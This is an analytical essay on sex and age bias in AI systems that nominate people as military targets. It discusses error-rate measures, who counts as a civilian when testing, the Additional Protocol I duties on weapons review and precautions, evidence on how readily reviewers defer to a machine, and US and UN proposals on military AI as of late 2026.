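The false positive rates are equal, but an attacker who trusted the flags would be wrong about 93% of the flagged women. To reach 77% precision for women while still identifying eight female fighters, the classifier could wrongly flag only two or three civilian women. A civilian man would then be about 40 times as likely as a civilian woman to be flagged.

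When fighters are much more common among men, no imperfect classifier can identify the same share of fighters, wrongly flag the same share of civilians and reach the same precision for both sexes, so someone has to choose which of these to equalise. The doubt rule concerns how sure an attacker is about each person, so it supports a minimum precision for every group. Treating civilians equally supports equal false positive rates for men and women. An army could satisfy both by wrongly flagging almost nobody of either sex, but it would need a much better classifier or would have to miss many more fighters.

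### Who counts as a civilian in the test?

Comparing error rates requires a sample of people whose status the testers already know. Such knowledge is fairly easy to get for objects. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), the Maven system correctly identified tanks 60% of the time in early tests, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30% in snow. The testers could calculate those figures because they knew which objects were tanks, but they would seldom know as reliably which men in a town belonged to an armed group.

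If an army tests the software against its own judgements, the test can even give the opposite result. In the district above, the software wrongly flagged 96 civilian men. If the checkers assume that men are probably fighters and count half of those flags as correct, they will record only 48 mistakes. The false positive rate for men will then appear to be 0.5%, half the rate for women. An auditor would conclude that the software was biased against women, and an army that tried to correct this might lower the cut-off for men.

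Independent investigations of strikes would produce better labels, but only for the people who were attacked. They would reveal little about fighters the software missed or civilians it flagged who were not attacked. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing a system in another, and that simulations and field tests give only a partial picture of how AI can fail.

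Better local data would help developers recognise ordinary behaviour. Just Security's *Gendering the Legal Review of New Means and Methods of Warfare* calls for data separated by sex, including data on how women and men move around and what work they do. Software trained on data showing that farmers in a district irrigate at night would be less likely to flag them for being outdoors.

But an army learns such things by watching civilians. Human Rights Watch points out that widespread, indiscriminate data collection may amount to mass surveillance, which human rights law prohibits. It also objects to armies reusing data collected for another purpose. A database built to show that men are harmless could later help the army find them. Some local knowledge doesn't require tracking anyone. For example, an interpreter could tell developers that local men carry rifles to weddings, but that would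 not provide the labelled sample needed to measure error rates.

### Do existing legal duties require these tests?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. It is disputed whether this covers software that only recommends targets. One can argue that such a program, like a map, is not a weapon because it harms nobody until a person acts on its output.

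Just Security argues more broadly that states must review AI tools that process information for targeting, along with the data used to train them. This view is more convincing for a system that nominates people, because choosing whom to attack by score is a method of warfare, as Wolf also describes it, even if the software is not a weapon.

A review might still miss the problem, because neither Article 36, the 1987 commentary on it nor the ICRC's 2006 guide to such reviews mentions sex or gender. A lawyer could follow the guide carefully without asking for separate error rates for men and women. Including gender specialists, as Just Security recommends, would make that question more likely to come up. But a review before adoption cannot cover the effects of a commander later lowering the cut-off or developers retraining the software on new strikes. Article 36 also does not bind the United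 States or Israel as treaty law, because neither is a party to the treaty.

Article 57 is more useful because it applies to each attack. It requires verifying targets and taking constant care to spare civilians. Wolf thinks the duty to verify is probably also customary law, which would make it binding on states outside the treaty.

He argues that the duty covers every step of AI-assisted targeting. An army decides which class of people it may attack, chooses a method and a set of traits for recognising them, classifies individuals, and then finds them. Care at one step is wasted if the army is careless at another. In his example, lawyers correctly judge that a factory is a military objective, but the pilots fly so high that they bomb a similar civilian factory instead.

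Sex and age are most likely to enter when the army chooses the traits. As a first precaution at this step, Wolf suggests measuring the false positive rate, because without it the army cannot judge whether the method distinguishes civilians from fighters well enough to be lawful. He doesn't propose measuring it separately for men and women, but he warns that software may flag civilians for their ethnicity if most fighters in its training data came from the same group. By the same reasoning, software may flag civilians for being male if most of those fighters were men.

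The duty is limited to what is feasible, and Wolf accepts that states may weigh the benefit to civilians against the military disadvantage. Halving the errors matters far more if two in ten flagged people are civilians than if one in 100 is. Stricter matching also lets fighters escape. In another of his examples, 99% of people who match every trait are fighters, but half of all fighters don't match every trait.

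This balancing could excuse a great deal, but it would not easily excuse skipping tests that take little effort. An army might reasonably argue that it cannot investigate hundreds of deaths during a campaign, but it would be much harder to argue that it could not rerun old files with one field changed. Lack of time also should not be an excuse if the army caused it. Human Rights Watch argues that a force that chooses a faster, AI-enabled method cannot use the resulting time pressure to justify skipping precautions.

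In *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, Bruun and Bo (2025) likewise see precautions as the part of the law that bias is most likely to affect. Article 57 is therefore the strongest legal basis for testing, although it does not specify a test.

### What a human reviewer would catch

Wolf describes two ways for a reviewer to catch the software's mistakes. The first is to check a trait the software has not used. His example is the reported check that Lavender's targets were male, which adds little if sex has already influenced the score. The second is to look at some of the data and ask whether the suggestion seems right, but a 25-year-old man will seem right to a reviewer who expects fighters to be young men.

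In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) tested how readily future officers defer to a machine. In May 2025 they surveyed 236 West Point cadets, 45% of those invited. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public, all aged 25 or under with some university education, from a 2022 survey in nine countries.

Each participant saw ten pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. They could tell the two apart by the shape of the wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice, sometimes wrong, that supposedly came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and they could change their answer.

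| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not follow correct advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

These are shares of all such rounds, including those where the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjustment for differences such as age and knowledge of AI.

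The figures in the second row are harder to interpret. The number of rounds analysed is about what you would expect if the researchers included every easier round with AI advice, not only those in which the AI disagreed with the participant. So many of the people counted as not following correct advice had probably already given the right answer.

The first result is encouraging, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove military training keeps people from trusting machines too much. The cadets were also better at the task, answering correctly 77% of the time in practice rounds, compared with 52% for the public, which is little better than guessing between two answers. People who can barely do a task have good reason to accept advice. The researchers still found a difference after adjusting for practice scores, but the surveys were three years apart, and public experience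 of AI grew a great deal in between.

The experiment also counted only changes of mind, so it missed participants who had already made the same mistake as the machine. Such shared mistakes are the main danger with sex and age. If software wrongly flagged 100 civilian men, a reviewer who did not share its bias might recognise 70 as civilians and leave 30 on the list. A reviewer who also found young men suspicious might recognise only 20 and leave 80, without deferring to the machine. Training against automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much, would not help the second reviewer, who is relying on their own judgement.

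The cadets also had a guide that let them check the advice. The researchers left the harder rounds out of this analysis because one feature of the aircraft was hidden in them and nobody could work out the answer. Identifying a fighter who wears no uniform is often more like those rounds.

Cadets switched answers almost twice as often when told that the advice came from an extensively tested source (8.5% of the time, against 4.6% for a source still in testing). That is sensible if the description is true, but an army that measured a system's accuracy with biased labels would give its reviewers false reassurance.

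A human can also override a machine that is right. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

Kahn and colleagues also doubt the best-known account of poor human review, that Lavender's operators had only seconds per target. Citing the Washington Post, they write that these early reports were probably incorrect, and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. Human Rights Watch still relied on the account, which gives a figure of 20 seconds, in June 2026. If Kahn and colleagues are right, better reviewers would make less difference, because the commanders had already decided how much error to accept.

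To catch assumptions about men, a review would have to withhold the person's sex and age, along with the machine's score. The reviewer would first write down what the person had done that would make anyone a lawful target. Supervisors could also include unannounced pairs of files that differ only in sex and check whether reviewers treat them alike. There seems to be no published test of either method on targeting files.

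### Rules and proposals by late 2026

The binding rules on verification do not mention sex or age. The ban on adverse distinction does mention sex, but it may not cover attacks. Most of the newer texts on military AI are not binding.

| Rule or proposal | Status in late 2026 | Does it mention sex or age? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 57, verification and constant care | Binding on parties; verification probably also customary law | No |
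| Article 36, review of new weapons and methods | Binding on parties | No |
| Political Declaration on military AI (2023) | Not binding | Not in its clause on automation bias |
| UN draft on autonomous weapons (May 2025) | Draft | Not in its clause on automation bias |
| Human Rights Watch's moratorium | Proposal | Its briefing names gender as a ground of discrimination, but the conditions for lifting the ban do not |
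| US Senate and House defence bills | Before Congress | No such clause in published summaries |

Under a 2025 draft from the UN talks on autonomous weapons, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, states would take measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". The Political Declaration, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, urges them to train personnel for the same purpose. Such training could stop reviewers from deferring to a bad score, but not from making the assumption built into the software about who is a combatant. The UN talks concern weapons that select and attack targets themselves, whereas a system like Lavender leaves the decision to a person.

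The UN General Assembly has a separate process on military AI, which led to informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026. States there would first need to agree on what counts as bias. Blanchard and Bruun suggest a definition based on skewed performance that leads to "unjustifiably different behaviours". Governments could all accept this definition and still disagree about men of fighting age, because some would say the difference in treatment was justified.

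Acheson (2025) gave *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI* at a UN side event on behalf of the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. Acheson called the categorisation of all men as militants an act of gender-based violence and urged states to keep AI out of military systems altogether. That description goes further than the reports about Lavender, in which officers checked the sex of people the software had already flagged. But Acheson also pointed out that such a bias might be deliberate. A test could still find a deliberate bias, but the army would not want to remove it.

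The ICRC is also pessimistic about the technology, writing in its *Frequently asked questions* (2026) that new military technologies, including AI, "often increase risks and cause significant harm" instead of making battlefields safer for civilians. Its views influence lawyers but do not bind states.

Human Rights Watch, along with the campaign Stop Killer Robots, wants an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions". It would last until states ensure, among other things, that:

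- the systems do not rely on unreliable data or data gathered in violation of human rights
- people keep meaningful control, including over the speed and scale of attacks
- users can explain and trace what the systems do

A moratorium would prevent software from spreading a bad proxy across thousands of names, but it would not affect proxies that people apply themselves, as the drone crew did in Uruzgan. The phrase "as the basis for" clearly covers a score that puts somebody on a list, but it may not cover software that finds a vehicle for an analyst to investigate.

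CNN reports that US law holds commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limits on where AI may be used in the process leading to them. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, concerns weapons systems. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the department to rewrite the directive, according to Liang (2026) in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

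Both chambers of Congress have put rules on military AI into their versions of the annual defence bill. The Senate's version covers both autonomous weapons and AI used in targeting. It would require tests in realistic conditions, a review of the risk to "nontargets", and training in how to question or override a system's output. But Liang notes that the Pentagon office that would check these systems faces a proposed two-thirds budget cut.

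The House version is less specific, but it would extend the directive to AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told Air & Space Forces Magazine that covering mission planning would be a "big change". That change would matter for proxies because they can enter the targeting process long before anyone decides to fire. Just Security criticises the Senate proposals for paying little attention to those earlier steps, including target nomination.

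Just Security lists misclassification by gender and age among the dangers of military AI, but it reports no clause that would require testing for it. A general accuracy test, such as the one in a separate bill by Senator Elissa Slotkin, might not be enough. The bill would let the defense secretary waive a ban on certain autonomous weapons only if, among other conditions, their error rate was no higher than that of trained human operators. A system could meet that condition even if all its mistakes involved civilian men. And the standard would be low if the operators also tended to mistake civilian men for fighters.

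The defence bill was still before Congress in late 2026. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress urged legislators to include robust safeguards. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposed questions for legislators to ask defence officials about AI targeting and protecting civilians. Legislators could usefully ask whether the department knows its systems' error rates for men, women and children, and who decided which people in the tests were civilians.

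According to Liang, the Senate would require systems to keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. This may be the Senate's most useful requirement against demographic proxies, because an investigator could use the records to rerun a man's old nomination with only his sex changed and see whether a woman who had done the same things would have been on the list.
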